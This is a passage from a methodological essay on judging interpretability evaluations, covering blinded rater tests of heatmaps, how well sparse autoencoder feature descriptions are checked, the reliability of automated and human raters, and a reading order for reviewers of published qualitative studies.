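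Someone who guessed would be right for 15 pairs on average, but might do better by luck. The probability of getting at least 21 right is the number of ways to be right 21, 22 or more times, divided by the number of possible sequences of right and wrong answers:

P(21 or more) = [C(30, 21) + C(30, 22) + … + C(30, 30)] / 2^30 ≈ 0.021

Here C(30, 21) is the number of ways to choose 21 pairs out of 30. A rater who guessed would do this well only about 2% of the time, so the team can reasonably conclude that the rater was not guessing. The probability of guessing at least 20 right is 0.049, and for at least 19 it is 0.10.

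The result shows that the heatmaps contain information about the network, since they change noticeably when the network loses what it learned. An edge detector would fail this test because it would produce two identical pictures, and the rater would have to guess.

The amount of information they carry is less certain. The rater was right on 70% of only 30 pairs, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

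The result does not show that the maps are faithful. A method could ignore which part of the photograph the network used and always put a spot in the centre, making it small if the network is confident and large if it is not. Trained networks are usually more confident than scrambled ones, so a rater who noticed the sizes could be right for all 30 pairs.

A harder comparison reduces this problem. The team could borrow the pictures that contain both a digit and an added shape, train one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and ask raters which network produced each heatmap. Because both networks are trained, general differences in sharpness or size would help raters less, and they would have to look at where each map is bright. Even then, a correct answer shows only that the map highlights the right object. To test whether it highlights the parts of the object that matter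 to the network, the team has to cover those parts and measure how the network's output changes.

Even if the rater had been right for only 16 of the 30 pairs, the maps might still depend on the network in a way that people can't see, as integrated gradients do when the display drops the signs. A small study can also miss a real difference. A rater who is right 70% of the time on average will score below the pass mark of 20 out of 30 in about 27% of such studies. With 60 pairs, the pass mark at the same 5% level is 37, and this rater would reach it more than 90% of the time.

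### A procedure for visual inspection

A team can put these lessons together as follows.

1. **Write the question down first, with its possible answers.** "Which heatmap came from the trained network?" has a right answer. "Is more than half of the bright area on the dog?" can at least have a written rule. "Does this look reasonable?" has neither.
2. **Draw the images at random, and include some that could expose a bad map.** Photographs with two objects are useful if the network's task depends on only one of them. For feature images, draw the features at random too.
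3. **Hide the labels.** Besides the usual blinding, shuffle the left and right positions in each pair. If scores can be negative, decide beforehand whether the display will show the sign.
4. **Add a scrambled control.** For heatmaps, this is the same network with random weights. For feature images, it can be a set of images from the middle of the feature's range, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment. Report how well people do with the control, and don't assume that it will be 50%.
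5. **Use several raters who work alone, and report each one's results.** Four raters who judge the same 30 pairs do not provide 120 independent observations, because a pair that is easy for one is likely to be easy for the others. To learn more about the method, add photographs. To learn whether the result depends on who is looking, add raters.
6. **Keep the images and the individual answers,** so that another team can re-code them or repeat the test.

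## Rating descriptions of language-model features

The features of a language model respond to text, so people or other models describe each feature from passages that activate it. Someone then has to judge whether the description is right.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. Researchers therefore usually work with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train separately to break the model's activity into simpler parts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, studied one for Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. At one of its layers, Gemma represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 3,584 numbers. The autoencoder turns this list into 16,384 feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original list from the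 few that are not:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is Gemma's list, f holds the feature strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training sets the values of W and b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training favours reconstructions close to the original but penalises using many features at once. Typically, fewer than 1% of the features are active on a token.

The autoencoder learns its features without a predefined list of concepts, so the features start out without names. A reader might call a feature "mathematics" if it responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", or "misspelled words" if it responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve".

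A description can be wrong because the reader missed the pattern or because the feature has no clear pattern. Even a correct description applies to a part of the autoencoder, which only approximates the language model.

### From human raters to automated ones

People did much of the early rating by hand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), an influential study of sparse autoencoders, used a manual protocol in which, according to Kim and colleagues, evaluators compared each explanation with the feature's activating examples. This method is careful but too slow for a whole autoencoder. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study took 45 to 56 seconds on average to decide whether a feature's descriptions were adequate. At one minute each, 16,384 features would take 273 hours, and the 262,144 features of a larger autoencoder would take more than two years of full-time work. Manual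 studies have typically covered about a hundred features.

Researchers now give most of the work to language models. One model, the explainer, reads examples that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature will respond. In *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the explainer received 15 samples for each feature, and the scorer predicted whether the feature would respond to each of 15 new ones. A description scores well if the predictions match the feature's recorded activity.

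### How the choice of examples misleads readers

Suppose a feature responds in 1,000 places in a collection of text. In the 250 places where it responds most strongly, the text is always about chemistry. In the other 750, it can be about any technical subject. Two people who read only the 20 strongest examples will both call it a chemistry feature, so their agreement would not reveal that the label is too narrow.

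Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by dividing each feature's examples into four bands by strength and drawing five from each. In the invented case, a reader would see five passages on chemistry and 15 on a mixture of subjects. Weak responses sometimes have less effect on the model and may be mostly noise, which is a reason to report how well a description fits each band rather than leave the weaker bands out.

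In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o only the strongest examples of each feature and asked it to rate their consistency from 1 to 5. Features from their new type of autoencoder averaged 4.44, compared with 4.15 for features from a standard type. These ratings may be fair descriptions of the strongest examples, but they give little information about how the features behave on other inputs.

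Sampling across activation strengths does not help if the collection of text is unrepresentative. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one simple concept when it represented something far more complicated. They attributed this partly to common text collections covering only a narrow range of possible sentences, and recommended testing a description on several datasets.

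Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found similar gaps in Neuronpedia, a public database of features and their activating examples. For one feature, the word "the" dominated the 45 available examples. The researchers then fed the model nearly every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. The feature responded to 22 tokens, none of which appeared in the examples. These tokens included "InThe" and the Italian "nei" and "nella", which mean "in the". The researchers concluded that the examples had hidden a pattern across several languages.

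Their system's most specific description of this feature, "Italian prepositional articles", scored perfectly on two tests, one with text that should trigger the feature and one with similar text that should not. But the feature had responded almost twice as strongly to "InThe" as to "nei", so the description was too narrow. The tests evidently did not include the English fragments that would have shown this.

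Testing each token by itself can also miss responses that depend on context. Another feature responded to none of the 255,994 tokens by themselves, but it responded to 39 of them after the word "Despite", including "flawless" and "reassurance". Someone who saw only the first test might have concluded that the feature was dead.

### Features that miss similar text

Activating examples show where a feature responded, but not where it failed to respond. If every example is a harmful request, a reader may assume that the feature detects harmful requests in general, when it detects only some. Anyone using the feature to monitor for harmful requests would then treat a request as safe whenever the feature did not respond.

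Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this problem. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it responds to text similar to its activating examples, and estimate it as follows:

1. Collect 15 activating examples, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with more weight on strong responses.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten new texts like them. It sees the examples but no description, so a badly worded description cannot affect the result.
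3. Run the new texts through the model and count how many activate the feature.

They applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features. Most of the features they could test did well. But of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 for automated interpretability, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) to at most a fifth.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate. If the texts are independent, a feature that responds to 80% of similar text has about a 3% chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten. Some of the 82 could therefore be fairly sensitive features that scored low by chance. The same feature would respond to two or fewer less than once in 10,000 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

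The share of insensitive features could also be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they started with. They left out features that rarely responded and features that often stopped responding when the team shortened those features' examples. They acknowledge that this selection may favour simpler features.

GPT-4.1-mini may have written bad imitations, so human annotators compared 102 texts with features' activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they judged 79% to be "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating examples. They judged only one of the 62 to be "unrelated". The annotators did not approve everything, since they rated all 16 texts written for other features "unrelated" or "weakly related".

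This is good evidence that the features had missed text that people would expect them to catch, but it doesn't show why. A feature may track something too subtle for the annotators to notice, in which case the description is wrong but the feature is consistent. Another feature may also have taken over some of its cases, which researchers call absorption. Jin and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that fails on "short" and "small" because those words have features of their own. An accurate description would have to include the exceptions.

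Autoencoders with more features had lower average feature sensitivity. Researchers who build larger autoencoders to get more specific features may therefore also get more features that fail to activate on some relevant text.

### Checking automated raters against people

Since a language model usually does the rating, several teams have compared its verdicts with those of people.

Liu and colleagues describe both what activates a feature and what the feature does. To find out what it does, they boost the feature and record which words the model becomes more likely to write. Boosting a feature for trucks, for instance, made words such as "freight" and "loading" more likely. Their system then writes a sentence connecting what activates the feature to what it does. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports that sentence, and a 4 or 5 is a pass.

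Two researchers rated 40 of these descriptions without seeing the system's ratings or each other's. One agreed with the system's pass-or-fail verdict on 38 and the other on 37. This is a strong result, because Liu and colleagues chose descriptions with low, middling and high scores. A rater who always gave the more common verdict would have matched the researchers on only about 27, by a rough calculation from the figures for agreement between the two. But the sample is small, and 38 out of 40 is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 83% to 99%. A second language model rated the descriptions from the main experiment and agreed with the original model on 80% of the verdicts.

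The researchers agreed less often on how a feature's input and output were related. They labeled each relationship "equivalent" (the same concept), "shift" (different concepts with a clear link) or "break" (no clear link). They chose the same label in 28 of the 40 cases (70%), with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.576.

These figures imply that chance agreement was 0.29. If the two researchers had used each of the three labels at the same rate as each other, chance agreement would have been at least 0.33, so their rates must have differed. With only 12 disagreements, chance agreement can be as low as 0.29 only if at least 11 of them followed the same pattern, with one researcher choosing a particular label and the other choosing a particular alternative. The researchers apparently drew the boundary between those two labels in different places, which a clearer definition might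 fix.

One of the main findings depends on the boundary between "equivalent" and "shift". With a language model's help, Liu and colleagues classified 215 features and reported that 70.7% were not equivalent, most of them shifts. If the two researchers disagreed mainly about that boundary, the percentage could change considerably with a different judge.

Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 100 features. The consistency ratings were identical for 91 features and within one point for 98. They also report that GPT-4o and the annotators sorted similar shares of features into each of four types. For example, GPT-4o put 38% in the type for concepts that many different words can express, and the annotators put 42%. This is weak evidence of agreement, though, because the two may have put different features in each type.

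#### How 97.3% agreement can go with a correlation of 0.74

Jin and colleagues report that their automated judge, GPT-5-mini, matched humans 97.3% of the time. They also report a correlation of 0.74 between the judge and humans, which seems low given such a high match rate.

Both can be true if one answer is much more common than the other, which is also why raw agreement was so high for self-corrections in the heatmap study. Suppose a person and a model each answer yes or no 1,000 times:

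| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 932 | 13 |
| Person says no | 14 | 41 |

The person and the model agree on 973 answers, or 97.3%, but the correlation is only 0.74 because it depends heavily on the rare rejections. The model rejected only 41, or 75%, of the 55 answers that the person rejected.

The same thing can happen if researchers count matches on individual answers but correlate the total scores of features. When nearly all features score between 0.9 and 1, a few mismatched answers can change how the features rank.

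This example is only an illustration, and the real counts may be different. It shows that 97.3% agreement may be enough for someone who wants to know the average quality of an autoencoder's features, but the correlation is more useful for finding the bad ones.

### Three models as coders

Kim and colleagues built a system, also called DECODE, that measures agreement between explainers in the way researchers measure agreement between coders. Three language models, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each describe every feature independently. The system splits the descriptions into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates a consensus score. When each model gives a single phrase, the score is 1 if all three phrases mean the same thing and 0.33 if only two do. A second score measures how well Llama can use each description to pick out text or tokens that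 activate the feature, and a third compares the description's meaning with that of the examples.

Three experts in interpretability used the system to diagnose all 16,384 features of the Gemma autoencoder. They worked in three stages:

1. They compared pairs of similar features and looked for concepts that the autoencoder had divided arbitrarily.
2. They judged whether the descriptions of each remaining feature fitted its examples.
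3. For those that did not, they decided what had gone wrong.

Comparing pairs of features revealed faults that no description would have shown. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", and another responded only to "state". Each had an accurate description, but the first did not represent a sensible concept because it excluded "state".

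Each expert labelled between 138 and 168 pairs or features by hand in about two hours. A classifier, a simpler model trained on the expert's labels, then labelled the rest. The final counts were as follows, with the number labelled by hand in brackets:

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
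| Well-explained | The descriptions fit the examples | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions miss a pattern in spelling or word form | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | The descriptions miss a shared topic or tone | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |

All three experts concluded that about half the features were well explained and that noisy features were by far the most common failure. The experts called a feature noisy when they saw no pattern in a limited set of examples, so they may have missed patterns. One expert wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature would respond, which would have been a good way to check. If the features really are noisy, better explainers would not help much, because the problem is in the autoencoder.

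The counts for the rarer categories are much less reliable. Expert 2 ended up with 17 times as many "missed syntax" features as Expert 1, although Expert 2 had labelled only six by hand and Expert 1 only three.

#### The expert who read the descriptions first

Experts 1 and 3 read a feature's examples and formed their own idea before looking at the machine descriptions. Expert 2 started with the descriptions. For one feature, the machine descriptions agreed on "missing". Expert 2 searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and judged that the description needed revision. In the last stage, the expert looked more closely, noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the description had been right. The same thing happened with two other features.

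Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives. They recommend that people look at the evidence before the models' consensus. The advice is sensible, but one expert and three features are too few to establish the cause. Expert 2 also spent the least time per feature in the last two stages.

Anchoring seems to have made the expert reject good descriptions here, although one might expect it to make people accept bad ones. The design of the study may explain this. In the last stage, the expert re-examined only the features whose descriptions had been rejected, so this stage could not reveal any descriptions that had been wrongly accepted. A stricter design would hide each description until the expert had written their own, and would also have the expert re-examine a random sample of the features whose descriptions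 were accepted.

#### How accurate the labels were

To measure accuracy, one of the researchers hand-labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, labelled them too, and the researcher consulted its reasons before settling on an answer. The researcher did not see the experts' labels, but reading a model's reasons before deciding carries the same risk of anchoring that Kim and colleagues warn about. They acknowledge that the result reflects one author's interpretation and is not independent truth.

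The reported scores are F1 averaged over the five categories, which gives the rare categories as much weight as the common ones. The experts' hand-made labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Together, each expert's hand-made and extended labels scored 0.37 to 0.41, barely above the 0.36 of an automatic baseline that used fixed thresholds and no human judgment.

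The baseline made different mistakes from the experts, however. It recognised only 10% of the noisy features and called 58% of them well explained. The experts recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features but rejected more good descriptions. The experts' mistakes are less harmful for someone who wants a reliable list of features.

Pooling all three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62, mostly by replacing classifier labels with human ones. The 233 features in the test were exactly those that at least one expert had labelled by hand, so no classifier labels remained after pooling. This replacement produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting added nine. Kim and colleagues present the higher score as a benefit of combining judgments, but it is no better than the experts' hand-made labels had achieved separately.

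The study also covers only one layer of one model, and Kim and colleagues did not test how the results would change with other explainers or thresholds.

### Whether agreement among models is evidence of truth

Three models answering a yes-or-no question will sometimes agree by luck, but they are much less likely to do so when describing a feature, because each could write thousands of different things. If all three independently write "mathematics", the agreement probably comes from a real pattern in the feature, a habit the models share, or a peculiarity of the examples.

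Three explainers would probably all have described the feature whose examples mostly contained "the" as responding to "the". Their consensus would have accurately summarized the 45 examples but missed the Italian words. Adding new text, rather than a fourth model, would have helped.

Models may also share standards that people do not. When Jin and colleagues scored features again with GPT-5, the scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of autoencoder. The correlation with people was 0.74. These figures may not be strictly comparable, but they fit the chatbot study, where models agreed with one another slightly better than with the researcher. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini are also hardly independent coders, since they come from the same company.

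Kim and colleagues call automated interpretation "self-referential" because language models both write and evaluate the descriptions. This is partly unfair to the scoring methods, because when a scorer predicts which texts will activate a feature, its predictions are checked against the feature's recorded activity, not another model's opinion. If a feature described as "mathematics" does not activate on new passages about geometry, the description is wrong even if three models agree on it.

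The result of such a test depends on which texts it includes. If a feature responds only to algebra, a scorer given the description "mathematics" could still get every answer right when the inactive texts are random passages about cooking and football, but it would wrongly predict activation on passages about geometry. Liu and colleagues therefore include near misses, texts just outside the description that should leave the feature inactive, and require at least 80% accuracy on these and on the texts that should activate it. However, a language model writes the near misses, so it can overlook the same cases as the description, as happened with "InThe".

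An untrained autoencoder is a useful control for all of these scores, much as a network with scrambled weights is for heatmaps. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used this control with image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Only two of the measures they evaluated reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They had designed both of these measures, which compare features with concepts that people had labelled.

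## Judging a published qualitative evaluation

Reviewers rarely have time to re-code transcripts or repeat a study, but they can still find most serious weaknesses by checking seven things, in order, in the paper and any appendix. The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. For instance, a reviewer can't judge whether four examples are enough without knowing what claim they are meant to support.

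### An order of reading

1. **The claim.** Read the end of the abstract and the list of contributions, then compare them with the conclusion. Copy out the strongest version, since other people will cite that one. Words such as "more interpretable" or "intuitive", with no mention of for whom or for what purpose, suggest that there is no testable claim.
2. **The rule that chose the cases.** Authors should give it in the methods section or the figure caption. "Representative examples" and "selected results" usually mean that they had no rule. In a study with participants, look for how the researchers recruited people and why they stopped.
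3. **The criteria, and when the researchers fixed them.** Look in the methods section, the codebook or a dated registration. It is a bad sign if a criterion first appears beside a result, as in "the map correctly focuses on the dog". "Themes emerged" is also a warning if the authors don't say which data the themes came from and which data they then coded.
4. **Who judged, and what they knew.** This belongs in the methods section too. "We observe that" and "it is clear that" usually mean that the authors judged their own work. "Experts rated the explanations" leaves out how many experts there were and whether they knew which method was new.
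5. **The records.** Check the appendix and any online repository for the codebook, the label given to each case and the agreement between coders. "Disagreements were resolved through discussion" is a poor substitute for a figure from before the discussion.
6. **The cases left out.** Follow the totals from the participants section through the tables to the results. "After filtering" and "valid responses" need a number and a reason.
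7. **The step from judgment to conclusion.** Write down what the raters or participants actually did, then look at the verbs in the discussion section. Watch for a change from "participants said" to "participants understood", or from "the map highlights" to "the model uses".

A reviewer should search the appendices before deciding that something is missing. For an interpretive study that doesn't count its codes, it makes more sense to look for contrary cases and a record of how the analysis developed than for an agreement score.

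### Two papers side by side

Suppose the paper with the four hand-picked heatmaps also shows an older method's maps and concludes that "our maps are more interpretable". The table compares this paper with *PatchLens*, in which two coders labelled 183 written answers about tools for exploring a language model. 32 people without AI training used the researchers' own tool, also called PatchLens, and 29 used an established one, Transformer Explainer. Everyone then wrote about what had helped them most, what had confused them most and what they would improve.

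| What to find | Invented heatmap paper | *PatchLens* |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "More interpretable", with no result that would count against it | PatchLens users "located their difficulty in the interface rather than the material"; readers can compare this with the codes, but the researchers named no result that would refute it |
| Rule for cases | None | Every answer from all 61 participants in the analysis, whom the researchers had assigned to a tool at random |
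| Criteria | None | 23 defined codes, which the researchers drafted from a random 10% of the answers and extended while coding 21% together |
| Judges | The inventors, who knew which maps were theirs | Two of the authors; no mention of hiding which tool an answer was about |
| Records | Four pictures | A definition, the share of participants in each group and a kappa for every code, but not the full set of answers or each coder's labels |
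| Cases left out | Unknown | Six of the 67 people who finished, with reasons and the group each belonged to |
| Step to conclusion | From four attractive maps to a general advantage | From what people chose to write about to where their difficulty lay |

The heatmap paper has no usable evidence for its claim, so a reviewer has to ask for a clearer claim and a new sample.

*PatchLens* is a much better evaluation, and many of its weaknesses are visible only because the researchers published so much. They compared their tool with a serious competitor, coded every answer and reported the agreement for each code. They also ran no significance tests on the code frequencies, called them descriptive counts, and acknowledged that their overall agreement was below the usual thresholds.

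Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47, or 0.58 after the researchers grouped related codes into families. Both figures already count overlapping sets of codes as partial agreement. Agreement may have been even lower on unfamiliar answers, because the independent coding covered all 183 answers, including the fifth that the coders had already discussed together. The discussion that settled the other 107 answers does not make up for the low agreement.

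This low agreement affects some findings more than others. The researchers report that PatchLens users more often described an initial struggle that eased with practice (19%, against 3% for Transformer Explainer), but the kappa for this code was 0.00. The most likely explanation is that one coder never used the code before the discussion, since two coders who used it on different answers would normally get a slightly negative kappa. The finding is therefore based on about seven people whose answers the coders did not independently label the same way.

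The evidence on jargon is better. Only 9% of PatchLens users complained about unfamiliar terms or assumed knowledge, compared with 45% of Transformer Explainer users, and the kappa was 0.65. The researchers say that the intervals for the two groups overlap on every code, but ordinary 95% intervals do not overlap on this one. They run from about 3% to 24% for PatchLens (3 of 32 people) and from about 28% to 62% for Transformer Explainer (13 of 29). The researchers seem to have understated their clearest difference, although chance probably exaggerates the largest of 21 differences somewhat. The difference is also unsurprising, because the Transformer Explainer tutorial uses many more technical terms.

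The main claim, that users struggled with the interface rather than the material, depends on how one classifies a third code. This code covers trouble understanding what the displayed rows, layers, cells or values mean, and it was the most common complaint among PatchLens users (38%, against 24%). The researchers treat it as a problem with the display. But the rows and layers represent the model's internal workings, which the tool is meant to teach, so the trouble could also count as difficulty with the material.

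If we count both this code and jargon as trouble with the material, between 38% and 47% of PatchLens users had trouble, compared with between 45% and 69% of Transformer Explainer users. These are ranges because some people may have made both complaints, so the true difference could be large or almost nothing.

People may also fail to mention a difficulty because they haven't noticed it. On a test of how language models produce text, PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 67%. This difference is inconclusive, but PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, against 3.30). Their complaints are therefore weak evidence about what they failed to understand. The researchers say in their methods and limitations that the contrast concerns what people chose to write about, but they omit this from the abstract, and they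 claim in a discussion heading that exposing a model's internals "shifts difficulty from material to interface".

Another of the study's findings comes from usage logs and doesn't depend on the qualitative coding. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Part of this difference comes from the tools' designs, since PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt and its tutorial suggests that users try their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example loaded.

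### Why one missing item can be decisive

Giving one point for each item and adding them up can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the heatmap paper states a precise claim, includes a detailed codebook, uses ten blinded raters, publishes every label and reports a kappa of 0.9, but the researchers still pick the four maps themselves. The paper would score six out of seven, even though it gives strong evidence only that those four maps look good, not that the method works well in general.

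*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes an imaginary audit with a similar outcome. Researchers claim to have found the parts of a medical model that recognise urgent cases, such as a patient with chest pressure and pain down one arm. They replace the symptoms with others, then restore the original activity in one part of the model at a time and check whether the answer "urgent" becomes more probable. The auditors find the data, the altered texts and the baselines sound, and they reproduce the main results on a small scale. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent" and never compared it with that of "non-urgent".

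Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.20, "non-urgent" 0.40 and all other words 0.40. After the researchers restore one part, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. "Urgent" is now one and a half times as probable as before, so the part looks important. But "non-urgent" is still twice as probable as "urgent", so the model makes the same decision. In the imaginary audit, several parts that had looked important have little effect, or the opposite effect, on how probable "urgent" is relative to "non-urgent". The auditors reject the central claim and recommend repeating the study with a better measure.

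For each item missing from a paper, a reviewer can ask whether the conclusion could be false even if everything else in the paper is accurate. The answer depends on the claim. One participant in *PatchLens* wrote that they had spent a long time on dragging and dropping and didn't think they had got it to work. This remark shows that the feature confused somebody, even if the coders often disagreed. But showing that one tool's users had such trouble more often than the other's requires reliable coding.

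### Audits of whether claims go beyond the evidence

Two groups have tried to turn the last step of the reading order into a coding task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a ladder with three rungs, which they illustrate with a model that refuses some requests:

- **Association:** certain internal activity tends to occur when the model refuses.
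- **Intervention:** changing that activity changes how often the model refuses.
- **Counterfactual:** for one particular request that the model answered, different activity would have made it refuse.

One study collected 186 claims from 50 papers about the inner workings of models and gave each claim one rung for the method behind it and one for its wording. For example, researchers may train a simple classifier to read a property from a model's activity, which shows only an association. If they then write that the model "encodes" the property, the codebook puts their wording on the top rung, two above their method.

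The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere in the papers, so reviewers shouldn't assume authors write more carefully in the body of a paper. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure describes language and does not mean half of the findings are unreliable. They also counted hedged statements such as "may encode" as if they were unhedged.

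Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding under human oversight. Seven language models, including another run of Claude Opus 4.5, then coded the same claims with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues had decided beforehand that alpha should exceed 0.6. It reached 0.66 for the methods but only 0.56 for the wording, and all seven models agreed on the wording of 34% of the claims. To their credit, Joshi and colleagues report that the wording result missed the threshold.

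The headline percentage is therefore uncertain. It ranged from 34% to 66% across the seven models, and it was 42% in the second run of Claude Opus 4.5. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless call a range of 47% to 54% "the robust conclusion". That range reflects only whether certain conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", count as strong claims. It leaves out the much larger effect of changing the coder.

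Joshi and colleagues' sample also falls short of the usual criteria. They chose papers to cover the main types of method, without a formal sampling scheme, and did not publish the list. They report 50 papers, but a description of their data files mentions 57. The seven models received claims that the first coder had already extracted, so repeating the coding with them did not test whether another coder would have picked the same claims. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% needed no correction, but the study does not report how often people and models chose the same rung.

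The paper's advice is also inconsistent. Its closing checklist, meant to help authors match their wording to their evidence, gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. An author who followed it could write "encodes" on the basis of an association, but under the codebook that claim would be two rungs too strong.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at whether authors state the assumptions that connect their evidence to a causal claim. If switching off one part of a model changes its behaviour, for example, the conclusion that this part normally produces the behaviour assumes that the intervention didn't disturb something else. One coder judged ten papers on four dimensions:

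| Dimension | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 2 explicit, 8 implied |
| Statement of assumptions | 0 had a section for them, 6 discussed some, 4 stated none |
| Test that could refute the claim | 0 had one, 3 had a partial check, 7 had nothing |
| Performance measure used in place of the assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say that the results do not estimate how common these problems are. Even with a random sample, finding no such section in ten papers would rule out only that more than about 26% of papers have one, by the same calculation that applies to hand-checked heatmaps.

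Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Kappa was 0.56 for the type of claim, 0.26 for the statement of assumptions, 0.52 for the test and 0.43 for the use of a performance measure. Either 19 or 26 papers used a performance measure in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

The one result Lin and Liu regard as secure is that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue. They couldn't tell from these whether a paper contained a particular section, so they would probably have found none even if every paper had one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coding didn't cover the full texts, but they still present this result as their robust finding.

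Lin and Liu also say that the low agreement about assumptions strengthens their case because it shows that papers do not state their assumptions clearly. This is possible, but vague coding rules could produce the same disagreement, and so could coding from abstracts alone. If the coders had agreed that the assumptions were missing, Lin and Liu could have counted that in their favour as well. They ask authors to say what finding would count against a claim, but they do not do so here.

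Neither weakness undermines their recommendation, which a reviewer can use without believing any of the percentages. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed.

### Checklists and evaluation cards

Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines on a public platform, where people could also post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published work. They want this because peer review can miss serious problems. As an example, they cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a network performed the same task. A third study later found that both were partly right. Their draft guidelines include testing random or complete sets of data, reporting negative cases, and checking that a method gives worse results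 on a random model.

They also built a simple checklist tool, in which a language model reads a written explanation of how part of a network performs a task and marks whether the text contains evidence for each of ten requirements. They show the result for one toy explanation, which met eight requirements and failed the two about repeating the analysis with different starting conditions and different ways of breaking ties. They do not compare the tool's verdicts with a person's or report whether it gives the same verdicts when run again.

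Such a tool can find omissions quickly, but it can check only what a paper reports. Authors may pass the item on cherry-picking by saying they avoided it, and may fail it if they drew cases at random but forgot to say so. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

One of their proposed red flags, relying mainly on subjective human scoring, would also mislead reviewers of user studies. They recommend automated tests instead, which suit claims about what a model computes but not claims about what confuses people.

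Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for anyone who introduces a new way of scoring explanations. Its 12 fields include the property the metric is meant to measure, its assumptions, its known failures and how it relates to other metrics. They based the form on problems described in eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025, but report no trial with authors or reviewers.

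The most useful field for qualitative work is "gaming risk", which records how a method could score well without giving better explanations. For a rating study, the entry might be that people prefer smooth heatmaps to speckled ones. An author who had to write this down might think of smoothing all the maps equally before showing them to raters. The card would need extra fields for how the cases were chosen, who the coders were, what they knew and how well they agreed.

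The form also has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better, and the one completed card shows why it needs one. The card's metric hides the most important parts of an input step by step and measures the area under the curve of the model's confidence. If the explanation is good, confidence falls quickly and the area is small. But according to the card, a method could get an undeserved "high" score by making confidence fall, so readers can't tell whether "high" means a large area or a good result.

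None of these four works tests whether two people who read the same full papers reach the same verdicts. An editor could test this with fairly little effort by drawing 30 papers at random from a conference and giving each to two reviewers, who would answer the seven questions separately and copy out the sentence behind each answer. If the reviewers disagreed because one had missed a sentence, a clearer form might help, but if they had judged the same sentence differently, the criteria would need work.
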